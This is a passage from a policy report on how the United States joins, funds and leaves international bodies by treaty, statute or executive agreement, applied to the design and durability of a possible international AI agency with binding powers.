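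The president can also make an agreement under a treaty the Senate has already approved. In 1957 the Supreme Court let the United States hand over an American soldier, William Girard, for trial in Japan after he killed a Japanese woman on a firing range. The security treaty between the two countries had provided for a later agreement on criminal cases, and the senators knew about that agreement when they voted on the treaty. No existing treaty provides for a later agreement on an AI agency.

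An agreement that rests only on the president's constitutional powers is legally safest where those powers are clearest, as in recognizing a foreign government. The Supreme Court has also let presidents settle claims against other countries, beginning with the Soviet property cases, Belmont and Pink. In January 1981 Jimmy Carter ended the Iran hostage crisis with an agreement that stopped American companies' lawsuits against Iran and sent their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran and the United States each choose three of its nine judges, and those six choose the others. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in Dames & Moore v. Regan, largely because Congress had long accepted such settlements by presidents.

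That is perhaps the closest a president has come to putting American companies under an international body by himself. But in *Medellín* the Court treated the claims cases as a narrow exception with a long history. A president who signed an AI agreement alone could not count on it to override a state's AI law.

Mulligan explains that courts are more likely to uphold a sole executive agreement if Congress has implicitly approved it or stayed silent. If Congress opposes the agreement, the president probably needs to rely on a power that the Constitution gives only to the president.

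Daniel Bodansky and Spiro argued in 2016 for a further kind of executive agreement, which a president can make without a specific statute if he can already carry it out under existing law and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration used similar reasoning to join the Minamata Convention on mercury pollution in 2013, and later the Paris Agreement. Bradley and Goldsmith replied that the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress must authorize every agreement. On Bodansky and Spiro's view, a president might be able to join an AI agency this way if federal agencies could already do everything its rules required.

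### Can a statute always replace a treaty?

The Constitution describes how to make a treaty but does not mention executive agreements. *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), by the law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, argues that Americans changed the rule for approving international agreements in the 1940s without amending the text. Many blamed the two-thirds vote for keeping the United States out of the League of Nations. In May 1945 the House voted 288 to 88 for a constitutional amendment to let majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate never took it up, but two months later it approved US membership in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank by statute. Ackerman and Golove see this as a settlement in which senators kept the Treaty Clause but gave up their monopoly on approving international agreements.

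Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, answered that the country cannot amend its Constitution by changing its practices. If a statute could always replace a treaty, he argued, the Treaty Clause would protect nobody, because any president who lacked two-thirds of the Senate would choose the statute. This is a strong objection to Ackerman and Golove's historical argument, but a weaker one to the simpler argument that Congress may approve an agreement on any subject on which it may pass laws.

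John Yoo, a law professor who later served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, took roughly that position in 2001. He thought a statute was enough for subjects within Congress's powers, such as trade, but that alliances, arms control and human rights agreements required a treaty. Hathaway went further in 2008, arguing that statutes should replace treaties for nearly everything. A statute involves the House and can change domestic law in the same vote, so the United States is less likely to make a promise it cannot carry out.

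Under Yoo's test, Congress could approve an agency that limited what companies sell, but probably not one that limited what the armed forces build. Tribe would presumably demand a treaty for any agency with a continuing power over state law. Courts may never settle their disagreement. In 2001 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether NAFTA should have been a treaty, because it considered this a political question.

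Senators therefore enforce the boundary themselves, mainly by custom. Presidents still normally use treaties for alliances, extradition, taxation and arms control. A 1961 law also forbids commitments to limit American forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or further legislation. Richard Nixon used legislation in 1972 for a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. Nobody has settled whether an AI model counts as an armament under the 1961 law.

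The State Department weighs eight factors when choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement, including the risks to the country as a whole, the effect on state laws, the need for new legislation and Congress's preference. The first three would point toward a treaty for an AI agency with binding powers. But the factors only guide officials, and a president could decide that speed mattered more.

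### The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the most important organization the United States has joined by statute since the 1940s. Tribe told senators in 1994 that joining required a two-thirds vote, but the Justice Department disagreed. Clinton submitted the agreement under fast-track rules, which limited debate and barred amendments.

Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, first demanded protection against foreign judges. A country that lost a case under the old trade rules could block the ruling, but a WTO ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Clinton promised to support a commission of five American judges to review rulings against the United States. If it found three rulings improper within five years, any member of Congress could propose leaving the WTO. Dole accepted, but Congress never created the commission.

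The House approved the agreements on November 29, 1994, by 288 votes to 146, and the Senate on December 1 by 76 to 24. The Senate vote would have been enough for a treaty. Before that vote, supporters had to set aside a Senate budget rule, which took 60 votes. They won 68 to 32, only one vote more than a treaty would have needed.

Under the statute, no WTO rule has any effect in the United States if it conflicts with a federal law, and only the federal government can sue to overturn a state law for breaking the agreements. If the United States loses a WTO case, Congress can change the law or let the winner raise tariffs on American goods. In 2015 the WTO authorized Canada and Mexico to impose about $1 billion a year in tariffs because of an American law on labeling meat by country of origin. The law was still valid, but Congress repealed the labeling rule for beef and pork within two weeks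 to avoid the tariffs.

Every five years, the president's trade representative must report to Congress on the costs and benefits of membership. Any member of Congress can then propose a joint resolution withdrawing approval. The House rejected such resolutions by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005, and the Senate appears never to have voted on one. A president could veto the resolution, so opponents would need the president's support or two-thirds of both houses to enact it.

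WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus, which gave the executive branch a more effective tactic. From 2017 American officials blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear appeals. Any member could do the same to an AI agency that chose its inspectors or judges by consensus.

### INTELSAT

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites but needed foreign partners to build the ground stations. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created a private company, Comsat, to develop a worldwide system with other countries. Liberal senators filibustered the bill because they opposed giving the system to a private company, but the Senate passed it by 66 votes to 11. Two years later the United States and its partners set up INTELSAT, the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium, through an executive agreement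 based on the act. Congress had authorized the project but did not vote on the agreement.

Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, which represented the United States, started with 61% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.6%. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore block anything, but it needed some European support to act. Comsat also managed the system day to day.

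European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's votes at 40%. The board could make important decisions with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three of its governors, whatever their shares. The United States thus gave up its veto without the Senate ever voting on the change as a treaty, and now needed three allies to block a decision that everyone else supported.

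Several researchers have suggested INTELSAT as a model for AI. The American lead in satellites explains the generous terms the United States got at the start, and a lead in AI could win it similar terms. But INTELSAT bought satellites and set prices for using them, so being outvoted could cost Comsat money, whereas an agency with regulatory powers could stop American companies from doing something they were already doing.

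### The Board of Peace

Donald Trump launched the Board of Peace in Davos on January 22, 2026, mainly to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza, although its charter covers other conflicts. IRIS, a French research institute, reports that the charter needed only three countries' consent to take effect, which it did the same day. Trump did not send the charter to the Senate or ask Congress for a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department based American membership solely on the president's constitutional power over the "conduct of foreign relations."

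Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026) concludes that a president could "possibly" join the board without Congress. The charter demands very little of its members. Their contributions are voluntary, and the board cannot act on their territory or make them join a mission without their consent. The United States joined the International Solar Alliance on similar terms in 2021 without a vote in Congress. Under one law, the State Department's general powers do not allow it to accept membership in an international organization, or to take part in one for more than a year, unless Congress approves. The administration may consider this law irrelevant, since it relied on the Constitution instead.

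The Board of Peace's voting rules protect Trump more than the United States. According to Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026), members decide by majority, subject to the chairman's approval, and the charter names Trump as chairman with no fixed term. He could therefore keep his veto after leaving office, and the next president would have an ordinary vote.

Trump's order giving the board legal immunity in the United States has a much weaker legal basis. The statute he cited covers organizations that the United States joined under a treaty or an act of Congress. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* (2026) concludes that the United States probably joined the board under neither. When Clinton gave the WTO the same protection in 1997, his order cited the statute that had approved US membership. If Trump's order is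 invalid, people could sue the board in American courts and perhaps seize its assets.

The administration has also changed its description of the board. In May 2026 the American ambassador to the UN told the Security Council it was an international organization. The following month Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators it was now an international nongovernmental organization, according to Hassan (2026) in *Board Up Donald Trump's Failed Board of Peace*, a critical commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Rubio said Congress could oversee only the $10 billion the United States had pledged, none of which had yet reached the board.

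Congress used its control of federal spending. In April, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to bar federal funding, according to his office's press release. Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Gregory Meeks, wrote in a letter quoted by JNS in August that the State Department had tried to send $50 million but withdrew the transfer after questions from Congress. They also wrote that Morocco and the United Arab Emirates had already paid in more than $100 million.

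A president can evidently create an international organization within weeks and without Congress. But the lawyers' cautious approval depended on the board having almost no power over its members, so an AI agency that licensed models or inspected data centers could not rely on the same argument.

### What presidents must report

In 1969 a Senate subcommittee began discovering military agreements that Congress had known nothing about. Congress responded with the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the State Department to send it the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of the agreement taking effect. At first, Congress could also cancel some agreements through a legislative veto, which let one or both houses overturn an executive action without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, which made the reporting requirement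 more important.

In 2022 Congress tightened the disclosure rules, effective September 2023. The State Department must now report every month on agreements that officials have signed as well as those that have taken effect, and explain the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect. For the first time, the law covers non-binding commitments with a significant effect on foreign policy. But it exempts commitments made under military or intelligence authority, and the Defense Department has identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements of its own, according to Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*.

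The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the results in *International Commitments* (2026), which covers October 2023 to March 2025, mostly under Biden. The State Department reported 223 binding agreements and 88 non-binding ones in that period. It reported 90 of the 311 late, on average 2.3 monthly reports after they were due. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time, and it spread the texts and legal explanations over four web pages with no way to search them together.

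The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations. It rejected the idea of regularly asking other agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything. Duncan Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the department's treaty office, thinks the record has worsened since the audit period ended. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026), he observes that officials build careers by negotiating agreements and get no credit for reporting them.

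Lawfare, a website on national security law, has sued the State Department for publishing agreements late or not at all. On August 31, 2026, a federal judge let most of the case proceed, reasoning that the law entitles the public to the information. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over foreign policy because the plaintiffs cannot show they were harmed, so the ruling could help others enforce disclosure laws.

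The department has so far used the same sentence about the president's constitutional authority for every non-binding commitment, including a 2026 memorandum with Iran and a political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. GAO objected to the lack of specific legal citations.

Even perfect reporting would only inform Congress. If a president signed an AI agency's charter months before it took effect, the reports would give opponents time to pass a ban on funding. The Board of Peace shows how a president can avoid that, since its charter had been in force for five weeks before Congress received notice that it had taken effect. Nixon, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes automatically cutting off money for any agreement that reaches Congress late. Congress has twice withheld funds for agreements it received late, in the late 1980s and the mid-2000s, but each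 time a government agency could lift the ban by sending Congress the text.

### Bills that would require a Senate vote

Some Republicans want to stop presidents from using executive agreements on particular subjects. In June 2025 Ron Johnson of Wisconsin introduced S. 1983, which would treat any pandemic agreement negotiated through the World Health Organization (WHO) as a treaty. The bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee, and congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation, showed no further progress by early 2026. The bill would have little immediate effect because Trump had already ordered withdrawal from the WHO, but it would matter under a later president who wanted to join.

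The No Climate Treaties Act, which John Barrasso of Wyoming sponsors, goes further. It would require the Senate's consent to climate agreements and forbid spending federal money to carry out any that had not received it. The spending ban is probably the stronger provision, because a president might claim that Congress cannot tell him how to make an agreement, but he cannot spend money that Congress has withheld.

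Since 1999, a statute has barred the United States from joining the International Criminal Court except by treaty. If Congress passed a similar law for an AI agency, a president who joined by executive agreement alone would be in the weakest legal position, because he would be acting against the declared will of Congress.

A statute requiring a two-thirds vote would be of little use against a later Congress, because majorities of both houses could supersede it with a new statute approving membership in an AI agency. The original bill would also have to survive a veto from any president who wanted to keep the option of joining by executive agreement. Opponents who want a permanent two-thirds requirement would need a constitutional amendment, as Bricker did.

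### What still needs Congress

A president acting alone could send delegates to an AI agency, share information the government already holds and promise to follow the agency's advice. He could not make it a crime to exceed the agency's limits, and he could pay its dues only from money Congress had already provided for such purposes. If the agency wanted its inspectors to have immunity in the United States, he would face the same problem that arose with the Board of Peace.

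A president could use some existing laws. Under a 2018 statute, the government can restrict exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology, so a president could block sales to countries that broke the agency's rules. He could also try to require companies that sell to the government to accept inspections, though they would probably challenge this in court. Neither power would easily reach a company that trained its models in Texas and sold them only to private customers in the United States.

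## Withheld dues and withdrawal

A country that keeps losing votes in an international organization can stop paying its dues or leave. The United States has done both repeatedly. Congress has usually decided when to withhold money. Presidents have left organizations and treaties without asking Congress, and no court has stopped them.

### Dues in exchange for votes

In the early 1980s the United States paid 25% of the UN's regular budget but had one vote in the General Assembly, which sets that budget. In testimony quoted by the Heritage Foundation, Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the UN, said that countries contributing more than 85% of the budget regularly voted against it but could not stop it from growing, because countries paying less than 10% had the votes.

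In 1985 Nancy Kassebaum, a Republican senator from Kansas, and Gerald Solomon, a Republican congressman from New York, persuaded Congress to cap American payments at 20% of the UN's budget from fiscal year 1987, which cut the dues by a fifth. The law, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations*, kept the cap in place until countries had budget votes "proportionate to the contribution" each made. The cap also covered the UN's specialized agencies, and GAO visited the World Health Organization and the civil aviation agency to work out what they would lose.

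The UN could hardly have met this demand. Weighted voting would have required amending the UN Charter, and most members would have been voting to reduce their own influence. A law journal commentary, *Unnecessary UN-Bashing Should Stop*, called the idea an "impossible dream" and said that the formula for dividing the UN's costs had come mainly from Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. to Lobby Congress for U.N. Budget* reported that by September 1986 even the Reagan administration planned to lobby Congress to restore some of the money, partly so that delegates would receive Reagan well when he spoke at the UN.

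That December the General Assembly agreed on a compromise. Before officials wrote each full budget, a committee of 21 countries would consider an outline, including the total, and decide by consensus. The United States could hold up the outline as long as it had a seat on the committee, but the Assembly could still vote on the budget itself. Kassebaum had already indicated that a committee on which the big donors had strong influence would satisfy her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*.

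By 1988 the UN had come close to bankruptcy, largely because of Kassebaum's law. Reagan agreed that September to release withheld money. The next month Kassebaum told the secretary-general that Congress was no longer hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress No Longer Hostile, Kassebaum Tells U.N. Leader*. The General Assembly then adopted its budgets by consensus for almost 20 years. In December 2007 the United States objected to one and demanded a vote, which it lost 142 to 1.

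Weighting votes by contribution would benefit the United States less today. In the mid-2000s China paid 2.1% of the UN's regular budget. The UN now charges China about 20%, close to the American 22%, so under Kassebaum's rule the two countries would have almost equal votes.

### The Helms-Biden terms

Congress continued to withhold money for new reasons. In 1994 it held back part of the dues until the UN created an inspector general's office. It also capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25% of the total, although the UN was charging about 30%. By 1999 the UN claimed that the United States owed it well over $1 billion. The United States was about to lose its vote in the General Assembly because its unpaid dues had nearly reached two years' worth.

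Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, who had negotiated the conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention, wrote a law that offered the UN $926 million in three installments. Before paying the first $100 million, the secretary of state had to certify that the UN had not tried to tax Americans, create a standing army or exercise sovereignty over the United States. The next $582 million depended on other countries agreeing to cut the American share of the regular budget to 22% and of the peacekeeping budget to 25%. The last $244 million depended mainly on tighter budgets and better auditing at the UN and its agencies.

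The certificate about sovereignty was easy to give, since the UN had done none of these things. Lowering the American share was harder because other countries would have to pay more. They agreed to 22% in December 2000, after the media billionaire Ted Turner offered $34 million to cover the first year's shortfall. For peacekeeping, they agreed to lower the share only to about 28% at first. The Senate accepted this compromise 99 to 0, but the House delayed the money after the United States lost its seat on the UN Human Rights Commission in May 2001. The House approved the $582 million shortly after the September 11 attacks.

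Withholding dues won the United States a lower bill and more influence over the UN's budget, but it took years and never gave the United States a veto over that budget. Withholding works best against an organization that depends heavily on American money. If an AI agency adopted a binding limit on training runs over American objections, Congress could cut off American funding, but the limit would still bind the United States.

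### The Palestine funding laws

Two other laws cut off money automatically. A 1990 law bars American funding for the UN or any UN specialized agency that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as a member state. A 1994 law bars funding for any UN-affiliated organization that admits a group as a state when that group lacks the internationally recognized attributes of statehood. Neither law lets the president make an exception.

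In October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States had paid 22% of the agency's budget, and it stopped paying at once. Two years later it lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference because of the unpaid dues. Trump took the country out of UNESCO at the end of 2018. Congress passed a temporary waiver in December 2022 that allowed funding to resume, and the country rejoined under Biden in 2023. In July 2025 Trump announced another withdrawal, to take effect on December 31, 2026. It will be the third US withdrawal. The first was under Reagan in 1984, and the country returned under George W. Bush in 2003.

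The laws did not stop UNESCO's members from admitting Palestine, but they probably discouraged Palestinian leaders from applying to other large agencies. If an AI agency belonged to the UN system and its members could admit Palestine by majority vote, the agency could lose American funding for reasons unrelated to AI. An American veto over new members would prevent this. Congress could also exempt the agency from the laws when it approved American membership.

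### Goldwater v. Carter

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In the early years Congress sometimes took part, as in 1798, when it canceled the treaties with France by statute. In the 20th century presidents increasingly ended treaties alone.

In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognize the Communist government in Beijing and end the defense treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate had approved in 1955. The treaty let either side leave on one year's notice. Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator from Arizona, and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, and an appeals court reversed the ruling.

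The Supreme Court dismissed the case in December 1979 without deciding who was right. Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, thought it was a political question, which the president and Congress had to settle themselves. Lewis Powell disagreed but thought the case had come too early, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. The Senate had voted 59 to 35 that June in favor of language requiring its approval to end a defense treaty, but never took a final vote. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, on the narrow ground that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognize.

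Presidents have been able to leave treaties in practice, although *Goldwater* did not establish that they may. In 2002, a group of 32 House members sued over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A district judge dismissed the case, partly because the members had not suffered a personal harm that a court could remedy. Someone who had been harmed by a withdrawal might get past that objection, but courts would still have to decide whether to hear a dispute between the president and Congress.

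### The law on leaving NATO

A December 2023 law sponsored by Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also forbids spending money on an unauthorized withdrawal. Powell's objection would not apply to a court challenge over such a withdrawal, because Congress has now stated its position.

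The president could argue that the NATO law is unconstitutional. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before the United States could leave the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. The Trump administration gave other countries notice in May 2020 without waiting. The Justice Department then concluded that Congress could not impose the delay, because the president's power over diplomacy included using the treaty's exit clause. The department would presumably say the same about the NATO law.

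Nobody has tested the NATO law in court. Even if judges upheld it, a president could bring American troops home or refuse to help an ally while the United States remained a member. Senators could put a similar limit on withdrawal in the resolution of ratification for an AI treaty, but it would not force a later president to send delegates or cooperate with inspectors.

### In and out of the Paris Agreement

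Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a vote in Congress. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement did not allow a country to give notice for the first three years. The State Department told the UN that August that the United States intended to leave and would keep attending climate meetings in the meantime, according to TRT World's *US delivers official notice of withdrawal from Paris Accord*. It gave formal notice on November 4, 2019, the first day it could. The exit took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after the election in which Biden defeated Trump.

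Biden signed the papers to rejoin the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States was back in 30 days later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back, in January 2025. The three-year rule no longer applied, so the exit took only a year. It took effect on January 27, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In November an 18-member House delegation went to the UN climate conference in Türkiye to press for international cooperation, but it had no power to return the United States to the agreement.

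The Paris Agreement's delay on withdrawal protected it from a US exit during most of Trump's first term. A longer delay would have protected it for longer, but other governments might also not want to wait if they decided to leave.

### Leaving the World Health Organization

Congress approved membership in the World Health Organization by joint resolution in June 1948. The organization's constitution has no provision for withdrawal, so Congress reserved the country's right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the United States met its financial obligations for the organization's current fiscal year in full. The other members accepted this condition. Each country has one vote in the World Health Assembly, and the United States has no veto.

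Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, after accusing it of mishandling the coronavirus pandemic and deferring to China. Biden canceled the withdrawal in January 2021, before it took effect. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left on January 22, 2026, with about $260 million in dues unpaid. The administration denied that the United States had to pay before leaving.

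Leaving without paying seems to contradict the 1948 resolution, but it's unclear who could enforce it. The organization cannot easily sue the United States in an American court, and members of Congress would meet the same obstacles as in *Goldwater*. Congress had already approved a right to withdraw, but had not said whether the president needed another vote to use it. The 1994 statute on the World Trade Organization lets members of Congress force a vote on leaving, though it does not clearly prevent the president from acting first.

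### The 66 organizations

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more organizations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) described them as contrary to American security, prosperity or sovereignty. The order followed a review Trump had requested in February 2025 of all the country's international memberships and treaties.

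The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. Some, such as the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices that no country can join or leave separately. For the UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law."

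Few of the organizations could have forced the United States to do anything. They include study groups on cotton, lead and zinc, a network of highway laboratories, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and makes no rules. The International Solar Alliance, which the Biden administration joined without a vote in Congress, is also on the list. Weak powers make it easier for a president to join a body without Congress, but they don't protect American membership afterward. A purely advisory AI agency could end up on a similar list if a later president disliked its advice.

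The most important withdrawal is from the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, on which the Paris Agreement depends. According to Lawfare, the Senate approved the convention unanimously. Trump did not withdraw from it in his first term. EconoTimes reports that the exit is due to take effect in 2027, and the United States would be the first country to leave. The Sierra Club's *What's Next for Global Climate Action After Trump's Treaty Pullout?* quotes a lawyer who thinks that leaving requires the same Senate process as joining, and reports that environmental groups might sue.

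### Returning without a new vote

If the exit takes effect, a president who wanted to return would need to know whether the Senate's 1992 vote still counted. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argues in *Rejoining Treaties* that it normally would, because withdrawal ends American membership but leaves the Senate's consent in place. She writes in Lawfare that two-thirds of the Senate supported joining, and that this support continues until the Senate changes its mind or Congress overrides it. On her view, the president could rejoin without a new Senate vote unless the Senate's original resolution ruled this out.

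Just Security takes the same position on the climate convention. The United States would become a member again 90 days after depositing its papers, and could rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days later. According to the environmental news site Grist, others think Trump's withdrawal cancels the Senate's 1992 vote, so a president would need 67 votes again. Those votes would be very hard to get because the Senate is now far more divided about climate policy.

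Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argued in 2018 that a president has no general power to withdraw from international agreements on his own, according to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026). If he is right, Trump's withdrawal was unlawful under US law, and the Senate may have nothing to approve again. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either leaving or rejoining a treaty the Senate approved.

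Galbraith's position has the advantage of treating presidents equally. If one president can leave a treaty without the Senate, it seems odd that the next should need 67 votes to rejoin. But her argument lets a president rejoin on the basis of a Senate vote taken decades ago, and opponents could reasonably ask for a current vote, which the No Climate Treaties Act might give them.

Under her theory, winning 67 Senate votes would be more valuable to an AI agency. A hostile president could withdraw the United States, but a supportive one could use the original consent to rejoin within months, if the charter and the other members allowed it. Senators who distrusted the agency could prevent this by adding a condition that their consent would lapse on withdrawal.

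### Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

A foreign government negotiating with the United States might still prefer a treaty if treaties last longer. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested whether they do, using the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. He studied 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, about 5% of which were treaties, and counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list. His data stop in 2012 because the department did not publish separate editions for 2013 and 2014.

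Nyarko compared treaties with executive agreements using survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an agreement will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. The method can include agreements still in force. He controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. In a working-paper version, he found that a treaty's risk of ending in any year was roughly 30% of an executive agreement's.

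He concluded that a typical agreement, in this case a defense agreement with Mexico made in 1982 under Reagan, had a 0.15 probability of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and 0.5 if it was an executive agreement. These numbers seem to be cumulative hazards, which add up the yearly risks and come out higher than the actual probability. His survival curves suggest probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.4, which is still a large difference.

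Sole executive agreements might have accounted for the difference in how long agreements lasted. The State Department's list does not identify them, but earlier studies put them at about 5% or 6% of all agreements. Nyarko treated the shortest-lived agreements as sole executive agreements and removed up to 10%, and treaties still lasted longer.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had left out how long each agreement was meant to last. Many executive agreements have an end date. For example, the United States made a series of short agreements to sell farm products to Taiwan, changing the products and amounts each time. Nyarko's measure counted each one as a failure when it expired, though the cooperation continued. In Koremenos's sample, which included 76 agreements with the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties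 to have a planned end. She also noted that a vague treaty may last because it requires so little.

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, noted that the State Department's list does not show why an agreement ended. The United States or the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. An agreement can also stay on the list for years after everyone has stopped following it.

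These objections weaken Nyarko's claim that a treaty is a more serious promise. His finding that treaties stay in force longer still holds, but some of the difference probably comes from the kinds of agreement that presidents send to the Senate. Extradition agreements, for example, are nearly always treaties, and few presidents have a reason to leave one.

### What the recent exits change

Since 2012, presidents have left or begun to leave at least three treaties from the period Nyarko studied: the one on medium-range missiles, Open Skies and the climate convention. His sample contains about 400 treaties, so these exits raise the share that have ended by less than one percentage point. But an agreement creating an AI agency would resemble these three treaties more than it would resemble an extradition agreement, because it would also be controversial and limit what the government could do.

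| Agreement | Approved by | In force for the US | Years before the first exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense treaty with Taiwan | Senate | 1955 | 25 |
| Missile defense treaty | Senate | 1972 | 30 |
| Medium-range missile treaty | Senate | 1988 | 31 |
| Climate framework convention | Senate | 1994 | 33, if the exit takes effect in 2027 |
| Open Skies | Senate | 2002 | 19 |
| UNESCO | Joint resolution | 1946 | 38 |
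| World Health Organization | Joint resolution | 1948 | 77 |
| Paris Agreement | President alone | 2016 | 4 |

The table includes only agreements that presidents left, so it cannot show how likely an exit is. The two memberships in it that Congress approved by joint resolution lasted at least as long as the treaties. Hathaway argued in 2008 that a president would generally find it harder to leave an agreement based on a statute than a treaty. Trump's departure from the World Health Organization is evidence against her argument, since he left after a year's notice and without a vote in Congress.

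US membership in the Paris Agreement, which Congress never voted to approve, ended sooner than in any of the others. This is only one case, and climate policy divides the parties more than most subjects do, but congressional approval may matter more for an agency's survival than whether it takes the form of a treaty or a statute. Neither form has stopped a determined president from leaving.

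## Could an AI agency without a US veto be approved and last?

For an AI agency to have much effect in the United States, the Senate or both houses of Congress would have to approve membership, a law would have to make American companies comply, and later presidents would have to choose to stay. Each of these depends partly on who can block the agency's decisions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a study by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for AI institutions, with jobs ranging from scientific assessment to enforcing limits. Three designs show how much the voting rules matter: a two-country council with two vetoes, a board that decides by majority, and an agency with weighted votes.

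### Who could block a decision

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to threaten human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations (floating-point operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, used about three times that many. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval.

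An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could also veto decisions of the technical body running the system day to day. Other countries would have to obey the limits without a vote unless the Council added them as members.

The American veto in this draft is weaker than it looks, because it can only block decisions, and some of the draft's restrictions apply without one. A training run in the middle band could start only if an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, approved it in writing. A Chinese official could therefore stop a training run in Texas by refusing approval, and the United States could not use its veto to override the refusal. The limits would also stay in place until both countries agreed to raise them.

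An agency modeled on the IAEA would have a 35-seat board, and the United States would have a seat as one of the leading AI countries. Scher and colleagues say their Council imitates that board, but no member of the IAEA board has a veto, and it decides most questions by simple majority. If all 35 members voted, 18 could pass a measure, and the United States would need 17 allies to defeat it. The IAEA has little power over American sites, but the tests below are for an AI version that could set binding limits on training and inspect American data centers.

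An agency modelled on INTELSAT might weight votes by computing power instead of investment. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 60% of it, China has 15%, and 19 other members share the remaining 25%. INTELSAT's first voting rule required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Under that rule, the United States could block any decision but China could not, because the other members could supply the extra points.

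Under the 1973 rules, the American share of the votes would fall to the 40% cap and the other 20 members would split the excess equally, leaving China with 16% and the other 19 with 44% between them. Without the United States, the others would have only 60%, short of the two-thirds needed to pass a decision. But the rules also let a decision pass with the support of all but three members, whatever their share of the votes. Any 18 of the 21 would therefore be enough, and the other 20 could outvote the United States.

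| Design | A new binding limit needs | Can the US block it alone? | Can China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-country council | Both members | Yes | Yes |
| IAEA-style board of 35 | 18 votes if all vote | No, it needs 17 allies | No |
| INTELSAT's first rule | The US plus 12.5 points | Yes | No |
| INTELSAT's 1973 rule | Two-thirds of weighted votes, or 18 of 21 members | No, it needs three allies | No |

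With the votes in the last row, negotiators could give the United States a veto and China none by dropping the 18-member route and setting the threshold above 60% but no higher than 84%. China would presumably refuse to join on those terms. Weighting votes by computing power would also let a country gain votes by building more of the data centers that the agency exists to control.

### Where the administration stands

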